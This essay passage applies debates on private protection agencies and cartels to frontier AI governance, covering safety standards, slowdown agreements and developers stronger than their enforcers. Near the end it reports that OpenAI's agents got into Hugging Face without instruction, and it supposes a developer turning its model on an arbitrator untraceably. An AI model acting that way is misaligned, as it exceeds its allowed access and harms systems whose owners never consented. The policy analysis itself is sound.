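Caplan and Stringham (2003), in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, replied that only some agreements are self-enforcing. A firm that joins a boycott of a bad business risk is protecting itself, but a firm that joins a price-fixing agreement can make more money by breaking it. Powell and Stringham describe one of their examples, the clearinghouses that American banks joined in the nineteenth century. The clearinghouses monitored their members' solvency but never managed to fix interest rates.

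Cowen and Sutter conceded in 2005 that price-fixing is harder to organise than arbitration, but argued that a network could still keep out new firms. In their example, an agency called Young Guns enters the market, and the network forbids its members to arbitrate with it. Young Guns must then fight over every dispute or keep backing down, and it will lose customers either way. Members might be tempted to make their own deals with Young Guns, but the network could threaten to expel them and watch the arbitrators for signs of secret deals. The network could also offer Young Guns an arbitrator whose bias was small enough that Young Guns would accept it rather than fight.

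Their most useful example for AI is the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA). American colleges set it up in the early 1900s to make football less violent, which required common rules and a way to identify colleges that broke them. The same organisation later barred colleges from giving athletes more than tuition, room and board, and in 1952 it approved punishments for colleges that did. A rival association existed, but it didn't stop the NCAA from acting as a cartel.

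Caplan and Stringham have the better argument about prices, because cartel members are tempted to cheat. But the NCAA shows that an organization with a good safety purpose can gain enough power to keep its members from cheating.

### Joint safety standards for AI

Developers would cooperate on some AI safety measures without outside enforcement. If a testing contractor keeps making mistakes that let models escape, each developer has its own reason to stop hiring that contractor.

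An agreement to slow down is different, because a developer gains by carrying on while its rivals wait. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs Call for Reining in Advanced AI Systems* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the heads of both companies have renewed their calls for lawmakers and the industry to rein in AI development. By Caplan and Stringham's reasoning, a purely voluntary slowdown would tend to break down for the same reason price-fixing does. To make it last, the developers would need a way to punish any that broke it, perhaps by getting chip suppliers and cloud providers to cut them off. The group could then use the same power against a new competitor, even a careful one.

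Caplan thinks a network of protection agencies would be weak because most crime is local, so agencies in Los Angeles would rarely have to deal with agencies in Boston, and because existing law and custom would supply most of the rules, leaving little to negotiate. Neither reason applies to AI, since an agent running in Los Angeles can attack a computer in Boston as easily as one next door, and there is hardly any custom about who should pay for the damage. Caplan also expects networks to be stronger when they provide a shared service, like Visa's central computer. An AI safety network could provide one by running a joint laboratory for testing models. It could therefore be fairly good at enforcing its standards, which would also make it more dangerous as a cartel.

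It may be hard to tell from a standard which of these the network is doing. Suppose, with invented figures, that it requires every developer to spend $1 billion a year on testing and containment. That is 5% of revenue for an established developer with $20 billion a year, but twice the revenue of a newcomer with $500 million. If the newcomer's models are just as dangerous, the standard is reasonable, and the people at risk should want the network to exclude any developer that can't meet it. If its models are small and fairly harmless, the standard mostly protects the established developers from competition. The people who know most about how dangerous the newcomer's models are probably work for the established developers.

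### Hanson's compromise

Robin Hanson, who proposed the damages formula discussed earlier, also suggested a compromise on private law in *Law as a Regulated Private Good* (2000). He agrees with Friedman that outlaw firms would probably lose customers without much coordination against them, and with Caplan that network effects may be weak. But he agrees with Cowen that collusion is a serious concern. Collusion could do so much harm, and the benefits of fully private law are so uncertain, that even a small chance of collusion would put most people off.

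Hanson would therefore let private firms make, judge and enforce the law while a central government prevented them from colluding and handled national defence. The obvious objection is that this government would take on other jobs too. Hanson thinks it might not if the public regarded those two as its only legitimate ones. He adds that if public opinion always came to favour a larger government, fully private law wouldn't last either, because customers would want their firms to act like governments.

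Hanson was writing about law in general. Applied to frontier AI, his compromise is a hybrid, and it could help if a standard kept out harmless newcomers. The government would need experts who could tell such a standard from a necessary one, which is a smaller job than writing all the rules but still not easy. The government might also act slowly. The NCAA approved its punishments in 1952, and the Supreme Court didn't rule against any of its limits on athletes' benefits until 2021.

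An agreement to slow down would be a bigger problem, because competition law usually forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less. A lawsuit already accuses four American developers of doing this. Hanson's government could make an exception for safety, but it would then have to decide how much slowing down was justified, which is a large part of the job that private law was supposed to take over.

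### A developer stronger than its enforcers

Cowen and Sutter analyse a dispute between two agencies, Able and Baker, as a game. Each most wants to stand firm while the other backs down, but would rather back down than fight. The game has two stable outcomes, one where Able always backs down and one where Baker does. Both are peaceful, but which one occurs may depend on which agency is stronger, regardless of which is in the right.

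Friedman argues that a protection agency wouldn't profit from using force to get its way, because battles are expensive and customers will leave an agency whose fights endanger their homes. This is persuasive for agencies that sell protection to households. But a frontier developer sells AI, and its customers might not know or care that it was bullying an arbitrator.

The developer would also be much richer than any one agency. If 10,000 agencies split the American population evenly, each would have about 33,000 customers. At Friedman's estimate of $20 a person per year, or roughly $160 at today's prices, each agency would take in about $5 million a year. A developer at the FRONTIER Act's $5 billion threshold would take in a thousand times as much.

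Together, all 10,000 agencies would take in over $50 billion and could resist such a developer. But they would have to act jointly, and Cowen argues that agencies able to do that could also collude against their customers. Having fewer, larger agencies would make it easier both to resist the developer and to form a cartel. Friedman's safeguard against tyranny by the agencies, which is to have many of them, would leave each one weak against a company much larger than any he expected a firm in his system to face.

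Powell and Stringham describe related work on enforcers that are stronger than their customers. Daniel Sutter modelled protection firms that can use their power to stop customers from leaving, which removes the main check on the firms. Peter Leeson argued that a firm much stronger than its customers would do best to extort money from them, whatever it had promised when they signed up.

A frontier developer could gain this kind of power without hiring guards. Agencies, insurers and arbitrators keep their records and money on computers, and many of them would probably use the developer's own models. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face even though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. A developer that deliberately used its best unreleased model against an arbitrator could presumably do more damage, and the arbitrator might be unable to prove who was responsible.

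A state is better placed to control developers for now, because it can freeze their bank accounts and send police to their data centres. Friedman would object that a state able to control every developer could also seize their models. He admits that no system is safe from a power grab ("safety is not an available option") and claims only that his would be safer than government. That claim assumes that there are many agencies and that customers can leave a bad one.

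The agencies would have their best chance against a developer while it was still weaker than they were. But they would then have the least evidence that it was dangerous, and their customers would have little reason to pay for a fight.
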